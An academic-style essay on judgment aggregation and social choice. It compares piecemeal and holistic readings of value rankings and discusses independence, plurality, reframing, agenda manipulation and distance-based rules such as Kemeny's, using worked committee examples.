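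Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, thinks that the stronger independence condition has absurd consequences. Suppose three members of a committee of five rank the wall above the library, two rank the library above the wall, and the committee accepts that the wall is at least as good. The three then change their minds and declare a tie. Nobody now ranks the wall higher, but no member has changed their answer on whether the wall is at least as good as the library, so the committee can't change its answer either. This objection is strong if the five are reporting preferences, but it seems weaker if they are judging value, because three of them now think the projects are equally good, and the committee's answer is compatible with that view.

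Dietrich's solution is to specify which propositions are relevant to which. The group's judgment on a proposition may then depend on individual judgments on all propositions relevant to it. For rankings, he counts the two directions of a comparison as relevant to each other. He also limits the unanimity condition to propositions that people can accept on only one ground. People can accept "a is at least as good as b" because a is better or because the two are equal, but they can accept "b is not at least as good as a" only because a is better. With these changes the conditions match Arrow's, and one theorem covers rankings both with and without ties. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes another route, through a theorem about oligarchies, and calls both routes "perhaps disappointingly roundabout for social choice theorists".

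### Equal, incomparable or undecided

The piecemeal reading can also represent opinions that a ranking can't. Anna might give any of the following answers about the library (b) and the pool (c).

| Anna's opinion | Is b at least as good as c? | Is c at least as good as b? |
|---|---|---|
| The pool is better | No | Yes |
| They are equally good | Yes | Yes |
| Neither is better, and they are not equally good | No | No |
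| She has no opinion | No answer | No answer |
| The library is at least as good, but she can't say whether it is better | Yes | No answer |

Whether someone answers no to both questions about b and c or leaves both unanswered, a set of ordered pairs contains neither (b, c) nor (c, b). A judgment set distinguishes the two cases because it contains a negation for every no.

"Completeness" refers to two different requirements here. A complete ranking has no double no, meaning a no to both questions about a pair, and a complete judgment set has no missing answers. The council can drop either requirement and keep the other. If it drops only the first, the number of permissible patterns for three alternatives rises from 13 to 29. If it drops only the second, Anna may leave questions open but must still accept whatever follows from her answers. For example, if she denies that the library is at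 least as good as the pool, she must accept that the pool is at least as good as the library.

Anna may answer no to both propositions because she thinks the library and the pool are on a par, in Chang's sense, or because she thinks they can't be compared at all. The agenda would need another proposition, such as "the library and the pool are comparable", to distinguish these opinions.

The differences also matter for the group's verdict. Suppose a committee has two members, who submit the rankings a, b, c and c, a, b. Both rank a above b, but they disagree about c. List and Pettit describe a procedure for rankings that puts one alternative above another only if everyone does, and otherwise ties them. This committee would declare a better than b, b equal to c, and c equal to a. As claims about value, these are inconsistent. The committee could instead answer no to both questions about each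 disputed pair. That is consistent, but it implies that c is neither better than, worse than nor equal to a or b, which both members deny.

A third possibility is for the committee to accept only what all its members accept and leave the other questions open. List and Pettit describe this procedure for judgment sets, and for value rankings it seems the most honest of the three. It only suits groups that don't have to settle every question. This committee could tell the council to prefer the wall to the library, but not whether to build the wall or the pool. A committee whose members held Condorcet's three rankings would have nothing to report.

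Allowing rankings to leave some alternatives incomparable changes Arrow's conclusion but doesn't remove the problem. Eisermann finds in *Arrovian Juntas* that a junta then replaces the dictator, and that its internal hierarchy can be surprisingly elaborate. This fits Dietrich and List's remark that Theorem 2 need not apply to partial orderings, because the agenda for such orderings need not be path-connected.

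### Whether opinions about c should affect a and b

Under independence, the committee can't use its members' opinions about the pool when it compares the wall with the library. Rabinowicz calls the corresponding condition for rankings "highly questionable". One argument for independence is that it limits the power of whoever sets the agenda. As Mongin explains, that person can't change the group's judgment on one proposition by adding or withdrawing others. This protection is only partial, because the choice of language for expressing the propositions can still affect the result.

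In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) gives a related argument from elections. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third. Another 35 per cent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third, and the remaining 25 per cent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third. Trump has the most first places, so he wins under a rule that counts only those. Yet 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, and Trump wins because Rubio splits their vote. A sensible procedure that satisfies independence would avoid this vote splitting.

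But Maskin thinks that independence is stricter than necessary. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank three alternatives a, c, b and the other 55 rank them b, a, c. With three points for a first place, a wins Borda's count with 245 points to b's 210 and c's 145. If the 45 voters move c to the bottom, b wins with 255 points to a's 245, although nobody has changed their order of a and b. Maskin regards this as reasonable, because putting c between a and b suggests a larger gap between them. He assumes an observer with no prior reason to expect voters to value any alternative more than another. For that observer, the expected gap between a and b is larger when they are a voter's highest and lowest alternatives, with c between them, than when they are next to each other.

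He therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's order of a and b may also depend on how many alternatives each person places between them. This condition still prevents vote splitting like Rubio's. Borda's count is the only voting procedure that satisfies it along with several mild conditions that most voting procedures meet.

The same example can be used against Maskin. If a and b are the only alternatives, b wins by 55 votes to 45. A supporter of a can reverse this by proposing c, which every voter ranks below a. Maskin would not call c a spoiler, because it takes no first places from b, but proposing it gives the person who sets the agenda the kind of power that independence is meant to remove. A council could also ask Anna how much better she thinks the wall is than the library. Maskin prefers to infer strength of preference from rankings, partly because people have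 an incentive to exaggerate it, but this should be less of a problem in a committee whose members are trying to give an honest opinion.

Dietrich objects to independence on the ground that some propositions are reasons for others. The court should surely consider its views on the obligation and the action when it decides on liability. This objection applies only partly to rankings. Anna compares each pair of projects on their merits. She doesn't infer that the wall is better than the library from her views that the wall is better than the pool and the pool is better than the library, though her opinions about the pool may still be evidence of how she sees the wall and the library.

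A different objection, which List and Pettit take from Donald Saari, seems more serious for value rankings. If a procedure satisfies independence and anonymity, its result for a comparison can depend only on how many people accept it and how many reject it. In Condorcet's example, each comparison in the majority's circle has two supporters and one opponent. A committee would produce the same numbers if two members each accepted that entire circle and the third accepted the reverse circle. Nobody on this committee would have a ranking, yet the procedure would have to treat it and Condorcet's committee alike. Saari concludes that a procedure that can't distinguish rational from irrational opinions can't guarantee a rational result. List and Pettit also consider a more favourable interpretation, in which independence is reasonable and the example merely explains why the paradox arises.

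Saari's argument does not count against the piecemeal reading itself. The council can treat Anna's ranking as six judgments and still use all six when it compares the wall with the library. Borda's count does this, and so does the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking closest on average to the submitted rankings.

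## Reading a ranking as a single proposition

On the holistic reading, Anna's ranking is her answer to the single question of which possible ranking of the projects is right. The agenda lists each possible ranking as a proposition, such as "the right ranking is a, c, b", together with its negation. Anna accepts one of these propositions and rejects all the others. Rabinowicz mentions both this reading and the piecemeal one but does not choose between them.

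The list has 13 entries for three alternatives, 75 for four and 541 for five. The piecemeal agenda grows much more slowly, from six questions to 12 and then 20.

Since each person accepts only one ranking, at most one ranking can have majority support, so majorities can't form a cycle. But often no ranking has a majority. In Condorcet's example, each of the three submitted rankings has one supporter and two opponents, and the other ten have no supporters. A majority therefore rejects each of the 13 rankings. If one of them must be right, rejecting them all is inconsistent, so the paradox remains in a different form.

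Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 applies to this agenda too. Accepting one ranking implies rejecting any other, and rejecting one implies accepting another if all the rest are wrong, so chains of inference connect all the propositions. The 13 rejections are inconsistent together, but any 12 of them are consistent. Two rival rankings can't both be right but can both be wrong, which meets the theorem's even-number requirement. A procedure that always selects one ranking and satisfies independence and the unanimity condition on this agenda must therefore be a dictatorship.

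### Why all disagreements are the same size

On the piecemeal reading, Anna disagrees with Carl, who ties the library and the pool, on only one of six propositions. Another colleague, Dora, submits b, c, a, the reverse of Anna's ranking, and disagrees with her on all six. On the holistic reading, Anna and Carl each accept their own ranking and reject the other's. They both reject the remaining 11, so they disagree on two of 13 propositions. Anna and Dora also disagree on two.

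Now suppose the council wants the ranking that differs least, on average, from those that people submitted. A ranking that m of n people submitted differs from each of the other n − m submissions on two propositions, so its average difference is 2(n − m)/n, which is smallest when m is largest. The council therefore chooses the complete ranking that the most people submitted, a rule called plurality over rankings. As *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) points out, this is ordinary plurality voting with rankings as the candidates.

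In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) defend this procedure for very large crowds. They concede that it gives no useful guidance unless there are far more voters than alternatives, because otherwise each ranking will probably appear at most once. If seven people ranked five projects at random, without ties, all seven rankings would differ about 84 per cent of the time. People who know something about the projects would agree more often, but a small committee could still easily end up with all its members' rankings tied. Plurality voting may also help a group find the right answer. List and Goodin proved this for competent voters, though Rabinowicz notes that they did not consider how similar the options are.

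Aggregation on the holistic agenda ignores similarity between rankings because the agenda provides no information about it. List and Pettit observed that knowing which judgment set a person accepts doesn't tell us how she would order the others, and the same is true of rankings. The council could ask Anna to rank all 13 rankings, but Condorcet's paradox could then recur among the rankings themselves. In an example from List and Pettit, three people rank the possible pairs of answers to two questions. Majority voting on each question separately causes no trouble, but the majority comparisons between the pairs form a cycle.

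### Seven people and two opposite results

Suppose a committee of seven submits the following rankings.

| Number of people | Ranking | a above b? | a above c? | c above b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c, b, a | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | a, b, c | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | a, c, b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes to no | | 4–3 | 4–3 | 5–2 |

Plurality over rankings selects c, b, a, which has three supporters, while the other two rankings have two each. Pairwise majority voting produces the ranking a, c, b. So the wall is the worst project on the holistic reading and the best on the piecemeal reading, although the committee members' opinions are the same in both.

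The wall comes last under plurality because the four people who think it best disagree about the order of the library and the pool. Maskin complained of the same vote splitting in the Republican primaries, where similar candidates split the vote as similar rankings do here. If the two people who submitted a, b, c reversed the order of the library and the pool, a, c, b would have four supporters and the wall would move from last place to first, even though nobody would have changed their view of how the wall compares with the other two options.

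The example also shows how plurality over rankings escapes Theorem 2. Three people accept the ranking c, b, a and four reject it. That ranking wins if the four split evenly between two other rankings and loses if they all agree on one. The committee's judgment on it therefore depends on more than the individual judgments on it, which violates independence even on the holistic agenda.

For this committee the pairwise result seems better, though it matches the views of the three less well than those of the four. A majority thinks the wall is the best project, and a dispute about the other two projects is no reason to put it last. The four share this opinion even though they hold two incompatible rankings, and the holistic agenda has no way to count it. Someone could defend the plurality result by saying that incompatible rankings are not a shared opinion, but that overlooks the four's agreement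 about the wall.

### One considered view

The holistic reading is more attractive when a person's comparisons depend on one another. Anna may have reached her ranking by putting safety before everything else and exercise before reading. Her three comparisons then follow from a single set of priorities. If the committee combines one of her comparisons with one from a colleague who has different priorities, it may adopt a ranking that nobody's priorities support.

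With three alternatives, pairwise majorities can't produce a strict ranking that nobody submitted. If the result is (a, b, c), the majorities that put a above b and b above c must share a member, and that member submitted (a, b, c). With four alternatives, the result can be a ranking that nobody submitted. For example, if three members submit (b, a, c, d), (a, c, b, d) and (a, b, d, c), the pairwise majorities give (a, b, c, d).

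On the holistic agenda, all three members reject the ranking a, b, c, d, so the unanimity condition forbids the committee to accept it. More generally, the condition rules out every ranking that nobody submitted. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, calls this requirement implicit consensus preservation. He proves that it is equivalent to requiring the group to accept anything that follows from each member's judgments, even if it is not on the agenda. The ordinary unanimity condition is weaker when it applies only to pairwise comparisons, so its strength depends on how the rankings are described.

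Whether the stronger requirement is reasonable depends on what the members agree about. In the last example, a, b, c, d differs from each member's ranking only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives, so it matches five of each member's six comparisons. It seems perverse to exclude it and declare a three-way tie, as plurality over rankings does. The members all think a, b, c, d is wrong, but one disagrees with its order of a and b, another with its order of b and c, and the third with its order of c and d.

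Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, discuss an objection of this kind to strong unanimity requirements. People may all accept a contrived "or" statement, such as "Either b is above a, or c is above b, or d is above c", each for a different reason, and it is not obvious that the group should then accept it.

But a less contrived statement can have the same structure. Dietrich notes that the Borda count sometimes puts first an alternative that everyone puts second. For example, suppose three members submit the rankings b, a, c, d; c, a, d, b; and d, a, b, c. Then a wins with nine points to seven for each of the others, and it also wins every pairwise comparison by two votes to one. If these rankings are preferences, a looks like a good compromise. If they are value judgments, the committee will announce that the wall (a) is the best project even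 though every member thinks another project is better. But the members disagree about which project that is, and for any given rival, two of the three think the wall is better. The committee therefore has reasons both for calling the wall second best and for calling it best, and which reason counts depends on the choice of agenda.

### Triples and longer sequences

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggested a measure of disagreement that takes account of both pairs and longer sequences. A triple (a, b, c) belongs to a ranking if the ranking places a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. As with pairs, one can count the triples that belong to only one of two rankings, then do the same for sequences of four or more. The shortest sequences are pairs, and the longest sequence in a ranking without ties is the ranking itself. If we counted only sequences of that longest length, any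 two different strict rankings would be equally far apart, as they are on the holistic reading.

Rabinowicz illustrates the suggestion with four alternatives. The table compares three rankings with a, b, c, d.

| Ranking | Pairs in only one of the two rankings | Triples in only one of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | 6 | 6 |
| b, d, a, c | 6 | 8 |
| b, a, d, c | 4 | 8 |

If we count only pairs, the rankings (b, c, d, a) and (b, d, a, c) are equally far from (a, b, c, d). But (b, c, d, a) results from just moving a to the bottom, and it keeps the triple (b, c, d), whereas (b, d, a, c) shares no triple with (a, b, c, d). Counting triples as well makes (b, c, d, a) closer, which seems right.

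The difficulty is how to weigh triples against pairs. The rankings (b, a, d, c) and (b, c, d, a) both differ from (a, b, c, d). The first differs on two fewer pairs than the second, but on two more triples. Rabinowicz leaves open which of them is closer to (a, b, c, d).

Summed over the committee's seven members, a, c, b differs from their rankings on 16 pairs and ten triples, while c, b, a differs on 20 pairs and eight triples. The closest ranking to those submitted is therefore a, c, b if a triple counts for less than twice as much as a pair, and c, b, a if it counts for more than twice as much. So under Arrhenius's suggestion, whether the wall is the best project or the worst depends on the weight chosen, and it is hard to see what could justify a particular choice.

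A group can also keep one person's ranking intact without treating all disagreements as equally large. *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014) studies procedures that find the most representative voter and adopt all of that voter's answers. It does so because finding the closest of all possible outcomes can be computationally very hard. If the most representative person is the one whose ranking differs on the fewest pairs, the committee of seven would adopt a, c, b. But these procedures cannot select a ranking that nobody submitted, so they could not choose a, b, c, d for the three members who almost agree on it.

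### Changing the question

Instead of voting on pairs, the committee of seven could first decide which project belongs in the middle, and then which of the other two belongs on top. These two answers determine any ranking without ties. Five of the seven members put the library in the middle, and four put the wall above the pool, so the result is wall, library, pool (a, b, c). Each of the three submitted rankings can therefore win, depending on how the council puts the question.

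Cariani and colleagues show the same effect in an example based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three deciding whether the parliament should move, whether the government should move, and whether the two should be in the same city.

| Member | Parliament moves? | Government moves? | Same city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
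| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers to any two of these questions determine the answer to the third. If the committee votes on the parliament and the government, both move. If it votes on only one of them and on whether they should share a city, only that one moves. Each pair of questions produces a different member's opinion.

Cariani and colleagues ask which procedures give the same result however one frames the problem. In their model, reframing can give any complete opinion the role that another one had before. Suppose a procedure selects an opinion that nobody submitted, and there is at least one other such opinion. A reframing can swap these two and leave the submitted opinions unchanged. The procedure then receives the same input, so it must select the same opinion, but to be unaffected by the reframing it would have to select the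 other one. An unaffected procedure must therefore always select an opinion that someone submitted. It also can't use the content of the opinions, only which people agree completely. Plurality with a tie-breaking rule is one such procedure.

The argument requires only two more possible opinions than there are people, so it also works for seven people and 13 rankings. A similar argument applies to distances. Reframing can turn any two different opinions into any other two, so a measure of distance that stays the same under every reframing must treat all differences as equally large, as the holistic agenda does. A council that wants to consider near-agreement must therefore accept that its result may depend on the framing.

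Immunity to reframing has other drawbacks. If every member submits a different ranking, a procedure that ignores the rankings' content can select one only on the basis of who submitted it, which violates anonymity. Cariani and colleagues avoid this by letting the group leave questions open. They also let individuals do so, and describe a form of approval voting in which each person marks every opinion she has not ruled out. Someone who is sure only that the wall is best would mark three of the 13 rankings. If all four of the wall's supporters did this, each of those three rankings would get four votes, against three for c, b, a, and the committee could say that the wall is best without ordering the rest. This removes the vote splitting only if the four are willing to leave open a comparison on which they have firm opinions.

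Cariani and colleagues acknowledge that plurality procedures may look too "holistic" because they ignore similarity. They value immunity to reframing mainly for groups that can't agree on a frame, and they see no reason to think that every decision has a privileged frame. But rankings may have one. "Better than" relates two things, and a ranking is just a set of such comparisons. Anna has to compare a project with the other two to say that it belongs in the middle, so the pairwise questions are more basic than the question about the middle. In the German example, by contrast, all three questions seem equally natural.

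A chair can also manipulate a result by changing what the group discusses. In an example from Dietrich, the chair of a central bank's board wants it to conclude that prices will rise, but two of its three members disagree. The chair instead asks the board whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. One member answers yes to both. Another expects no growth but accepts that growth would cause inflation, and the third expects growth but denies that it would cause inflation. Both propositions get a majority, and together they imply that prices will rise.

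Plurality over rankings does not prevent this kind of manipulation. If the committee of seven ranks only the wall and the library, the wall wins by four votes to three. A chair who favours the library can add the pool to the list. The wall's supporters then split their votes between different rankings, and the ranking c, b, a wins, which puts the library above the wall.

Dietrich proves that if changing the agenda can never reverse any of the group's judgments, including those that merely follow from what it accepts, then on any agenda with more than one issue the procedure is either a dictatorship or always gives the same result. A weaker requirement is that changing the agenda never reverses a judgment that all the members share. Procedures that always select some member's complete judgment set, such as plurality over rankings, meet this requirement. The chair could use the pool to put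 the library above the wall only because some members already ranked it there.

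## Choosing the ranking closest to what individuals said

No procedure satisfies every condition that theorists have found attractive. Rabinowicz therefore suggests starting from the purpose of combining rankings. If the purpose is to let people influence the result as much as possible, the group should adopt the ranking most similar, on average, to those its members submitted. If choosing rankings this way violates a condition such as independence, and we can see why, that may be a reason to give up the condition.

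The mathematician John Kemeny proposed such a procedure for rankings in 1959. *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pigozzi, 2006) proposed one for judgment sets, borrowing a method that computer scientists use to merge databases that contradict one another. Pigozzi's procedure can produce only consistent judgment sets, so the group can't contradict itself as the court did.

Both procedures minimise the average distance to the members' opinions. A group could instead minimise the largest distance to any one member's opinion, which sometimes produces the opposite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a reason to prefer the average when people are making judgments, which is that the group wants to make the right decision rather than spread dissatisfaction fairly.

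### Kemeny's distance

The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of ordered pairs that belong to only one of them. Anna's ranking is a, c, b. Carl also puts a first but ties b and c, so his ranking contains one pair that hers lacks, (b, c), and the distance is 1. Dora reverses Anna's ranking, so the distance between their rankings is 6. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) calculates the same distance one comparison at a time. Two alternatives add 0 if the rankings agree about them, 1 if only one ranking ties them, and 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking or rankings with the smallest average distance to those submitted.

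Pigozzi used the Hamming distance, the number of judgments that belong to exactly one of two judgment sets. On the piecemeal reading, Carl accepts that b is at least as good as c, and Anna accepts the negation. Each of these judgments belongs to only one of the two sets, so the Hamming distance is 2. Whenever a pair belongs to only one of two rankings, one person accepts a proposition and the other accepts its negation, so the Hamming distance is always twice the Kemeny distance. Doubling all the distances doesn't change which average is smallest, so both measures select the same rankings. Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, counts replacing a proposition with its negation as one change, which halves the Hamming distance and doesn't change the result either.

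Suppose nobody submits a tie. If the group ranks a above b, this adds 2 to the total distance for every member who ranks b above a. If the group ties them, this adds 1 for every member. It is therefore always cheapest to side with the majority, and if the majority comparisons form a ranking, the Kemeny rule selects it. In the committee of seven that gave opposite results on the two readings, it selects a, c, b, as pairwise majority voting did. (When members do submit ties, the rule can violate the Pareto condition.)

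### How a third alternative can reverse a comparison

Call a list of everyone's rankings a profile. Here are two profiles for a committee of seven.

| | Rankings submitted | a against b | b against c | a against c | Kemeny result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | Four a, b, c; three b, a, c | 4–3 | 7–0 | 7–0 | a, b, c |
| Profile 2 | Two a, b, c; two c, a, b; three b, c, a | 4–3 | 5–2 | 2–5 | b, c, a |

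In Profile 1 the majorities agree with one another, and the rule's result matches them. In Profile 2 they form a cycle, with a above b, b above c, and c above a. The ranking b, c, a contradicts four members on a and b, two on b and c, and two on a and c. Each contradicted comparison adds 2, so the total distance is 16. The other two rankings that people submitted each have a total of 20, and every ranking other than b, c, a has a total of at least 19.

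The committee thus ranks a above b in Profile 1 and b above a in Profile 2, although four of its seven members rank a above b in both profiles. This violates independence. According to Rabinowicz, Kemeny knew this and concluded that independence was not a reasonable requirement.

Profile 2 shows why he may have been right. The committee has to overrule one of the three majorities, and overruling the majority of four contradicts fewer individual judgments than overruling a majority of five. Under independence, the committee could not consider the other two majorities when it compares a with b. Someone who noticed that her own three comparisons formed a circle would probably give up the one she was least sure of. The committee does something similar when it overrules the smallest majority, if we can treat the size of a majority as a rough substitute for confidence.

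This defence explains why a group that wants similarity should give up independence, but not why it should want similarity. Duddy and Piggins (2011) end *A measure of distance between judgment sets* by asking whether anyone can find an axiomatic basis for minimising that distance. They note that Young and Levenglick found one for Kemeny's rule in 1978. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) lists some of the properties that make Kemeny's rule attractive. For example, the rule treats all alternatives alike, and if two committees separately arrive at the same ranking, they will also arrive at it if they merge. The rule has a different kind of support if, on certain assumptions, its result is also the ranking most likely to be true.

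### What lies between two rankings

Condorcet's three rankings (a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b) create a difficulty for Kemeny's distance. Any two of them differ on four ordered pairs, so each has an average distance of (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8/3 from the profile. The ranking that ties all three alternatives differs from each submitted ranking on three ordered pairs, so its average distance is 3. The Kemeny rule therefore selects the three submitted rankings over the three-way tie. Rabinowicz thinks the tie is the natural compromise here, and worries that Kemeny's measure isn't favourable enough to compromises.

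In 1978 Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford proposed a measure that gives the result he has in mind. They number the positions in each ranking from the top, and tied alternatives share the average of the positions they occupy. To find the distance between two rankings, they take the difference between each alternative's two numbers and add up these differences. The ranking a, b, c gives a, b and c the numbers 1, 2 and 3, while the ranking b, c, a gives them 3, 1 and 2. The differences are 2, 1 and 1, so the distance is 4. In the three-way tie every alternative has the number 2, so the tie's distance from every submitted ranking is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

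| Possible result | Average Kemeny distance | Average Cook–Seiford distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three submitted rankings | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| All three alternatives tied | 3 | 2 |

The two measures rest on nearly the same axioms. Both require that if one ranking lies between two others, its distances from those two add up to their distance from each other. But the measures use different definitions of "between".

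Kemeny and his co-author Laurie Snell count a ranking as between two others if it contains every pair that both contain and no pair that neither contains. The three-way tie contains (c, b), which means that the pool is at least as good as the library. Neither a, b, c nor b, c, a contains this pair, so the tie is not between them. The distance from one to the other through the tie is 3 + 3 = 6, while the direct distance is 4. Cook and Seiford count a ranking as between two others if each alternative's number lies between its numbers in those two. The tie gives each alternative the number 2, which lies between 1 and 3, between 2 and 1, and between 3 and 2. The tie is therefore between the two rankings, and the distances through it add up to the direct distance, 2 + 2 = 4.

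If the rankings are value rankings, Kemeny and Snell's definition seems better. The members who submitted a, b, c and b, c, a both think the library is better than the pool, so calling the two equally good is not halfway between their opinions. In a value ranking, a three-way tie means that all three projects are equally good, but no one on the committee thinks that even two of them are. The tie may look like a compromise partly because people also use ties to express indecision.

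Even with a different penalty for ties, no proper distance that adds up disagreements pair by pair, giving every pair the same weight, can select the three-way tie here. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) describes work by Akbari and Escobedo on a family of distances with an adjustable penalty for ties, of which Kemeny's is a special case. Suppose that a tie in only one of two rankings adds t to the distance, where Kemeny adds 1, and that opposite orders still add 2. The average distance of the three-way tie is then 3t, which is less than 8/3 only if t is below 8/9. But if t is below 1, going from "a above b" to "b above a" by way of a tie adds less distance than going directly. This breaks the triangle inequality, the standard requirement that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the measure is not a proper distance.

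### Disagreements that follow from other disagreements

Duddy and Piggins object to the Hamming distance because it counts some disagreements twice. In the breach-of-contract case, two of the judges accept that the defendant had an obligation but disagree about whether he did the forbidden thing, so they must also disagree about liability. The Hamming distance counts both disagreements, though the second follows from the first.

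Their own measure of the distance between two judgment sets is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. Two sets are one step apart if no other consistent set lies between them. A set lies between two others if it agrees with at least one of them on every proposition. Judge 1 is one step from each of his colleagues, who are two steps from each other. His opinion therefore has the smallest average distance from the three opinions, 2/3 against 1 for each of the others, so the court adopts it and finds the defendant liable. Under the Hamming distance, the three opinions tie.

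On an agenda that contains two independent propositions and their conjunction, this measure always gives the same result as voting on the two propositions and inferring the third. Two of the three judges deny liability, but their votes on liability do not affect the result. That is reasonable if they reached their views on liability only by applying the doctrine, but less reasonable if they were surer of the verdict than of the grounds for it.

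The objection also applies to rankings. Suppose one ranking puts a first and ties b and c, while another ties all three. The Kemeny distance between them is 2, because only the three-way tie contains (b, a) and (c, a). But if b and c are equally good, either both are at least as good as a or neither is, so Duddy and Piggins count one disagreement. Anna's and Dora's opposite rankings are six apart on Kemeny's measure and four apart on Duddy and Piggins's. Starting from a, c, b, the four steps are to tie b with c, tie all three, raise b above the other two, and put c above a.

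On Condorcet's profile, any two submitted rankings are four steps apart, and each is two steps from the three-way tie. The average distance is again 8/3 for a submitted ranking and 2 for the tie, so the tie is closest, as it is with Cook and Seiford's measure.

A drawback of Duddy and Piggins's measure is that a ranking can be a compromise between two others on every comparison and still not lie on any shortest path between them. For example, the ranking b, a, c agrees with either a, b, c or c, b, a on every comparison, so it lies between them in Kemeny and Snell's sense. But under Duddy and Piggins's measure, it is two steps from a, b, c and four from c, b, a, which are only four steps from each other.

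The double-counting objection is clearest when the list of alternatives contains near-copies. Suppose the council presents four designs for the library, and every member in Profile 2 considers them equally good. On Kemeny's measure, each comparison between the library and another project now counts four times. The ranking b, c, a, with all four designs at the top, has a total distance of 52, while a, b, c has 50, so the wall moves from last place to first without anyone changing their mind about it. Duddy and Piggins's distances stay the same, because moving the wall past four tied designs takes no more steps than moving it past one. A defender of Kemeny's measure could merge the designs before counting, but this would be harder to justify if some members saw slight differences between them.

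### How much depends on the choice of distance

In the committee of seven from the previous section, three members submitted the ranking c, b, a, two submitted a, b, c, and two submitted a, c, b. The table gives the total distance from these seven rankings to each of four possible results, using four distance measures. The drastic distance is 0 between identical rankings and 1 between any others, so minimising the total selects the ranking that the most members submitted, which is plurality over rankings.

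| Possible result | Kemeny | Cook–Seiford | Duddy–Piggins | Drastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 16 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| a first, b and c tied | 19 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| All three tied | 21 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| c, b, a | 20 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Each measure selects a different row, and none of the other nine rankings does better on any measure. The wall ranks first under Kemeny's measure and Duddy and Piggins's, no higher than the other projects under Cook and Seiford's, and last under the drastic measure.

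Cook and Seiford's result is hard to accept, because the committee would have to announce that all three projects are equally good. Yet a majority ranks the wall above each of the others, a larger majority ranks the pool above the library, and these majorities don't conflict. The three-way tie wins because it is at most 2 away from any strict ranking of three alternatives. Duddy and Piggins's result is odd in another way, since it matches the 4–3 majorities for the wall but not the 5–2 majority for the pool over the library. For this committee, at least, Kemeny's distance works best, even if it counts some disagreements twice.

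Much of the dispute is about ties. If neither the members nor the committee may tie alternatives, Duddy and Piggins's measure counts the comparisons on which two rankings differ. This is half the Kemeny distance, so the two measures select the same rankings. Cook and Seiford's measure becomes Spearman's footrule. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* notes that the footrule is between one and two times the number of comparisons on which two rankings differ, and so between half the Kemeny distance and the full distance. The footrule and the Kemeny distance can still give different results. Without ties, the three rankings that the committee of seven submitted are equally close to the members' rankings under the footrule, while Kemeny's distance still selects a, c, b.

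*Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* criticises researchers for treating Kemeny's problem as the whole problem of combining rankings and paying little attention to the distance they use. The choice of distance matters because very different procedures can be described as minimising one. According to *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024), Borda's count, plurality voting and Kemeny's rule can all be derived by combining a suitable distance with a suitable definition of consensus. In *Some Complexity Results for Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Jamroga and Slavkovik even construct a distance, which they admit is utterly artificial, that meets all the standard mathematical requirements but for which no computer program could always tell whether a result is the closest one. Minimising a distance therefore does little to justify a procedure unless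 that distance measures a kind of disagreement the group cares about.

A group can also minimise something other than the average distance to its members. Miller and Osherson (2009) compared several such methods for judgment sets. One of them, Endpoint, selects the consistent set nearest to the majority judgments. In Profile 2, where the majorities form a circle, it produces a tie between a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, because it ignores the sizes of the majorities. Another, Full, finds the smallest change in the members' opinions that would make the majority judgments consistent. In Profile 2, only one member who submitted a, b, c has to swap a and b, and the majorities then give b, c, a, the same result as the Kemeny rule. *Comparing Methods for Distance-based Many-valued Judgment Aggregation* (Thölke and Fermüller, 2026) extends this comparison to judgments that allow more than two truth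 values.

### When several rankings are equally close

Minimising distance often produces a tie. Dietrich regards such ties as a rare coincidence in large groups, but committees are usually small. They can also be evenly divided, and then a compromise ranking can never win outright. Suppose half the members submit one ranking and half submit another, at a distance d from the first. Each of these two has an average distance of d/2 from the members' rankings. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any third ranking to these two add up to at least d, so its average distance is at least d/2.

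Rabinowicz overlooks this when he says that the Kemeny rule selects only the all-equal ranking if half the voters rank four alternatives in one order and half in the reverse order. Every ranking of the four, including the all-equal ranking and each camp's own, has an average distance of 6 from the voters' rankings, so the rule gives no guidance in this case.

A group with several equally close rankings can pick one, perhaps by lot. Procedures are required to always give an answer, but Rabinowicz thinks the lack of a unique result is a fairly harmless departure from this requirement, because the procedure still determines which results are admissible. If the rankings express preferences, picking one seems unobjectionable, since the town has to build something. But if they express judgments, a committee with Condorcet's profile that picks a, b, c asserts that the wall is the best project, even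 though rankings that put the library or the pool first are just as close to what its members think. Rabinowicz suggests that withholding judgment may be reasonable, or even mandatory, in such a case, and he sees no similar requirement for preferences.

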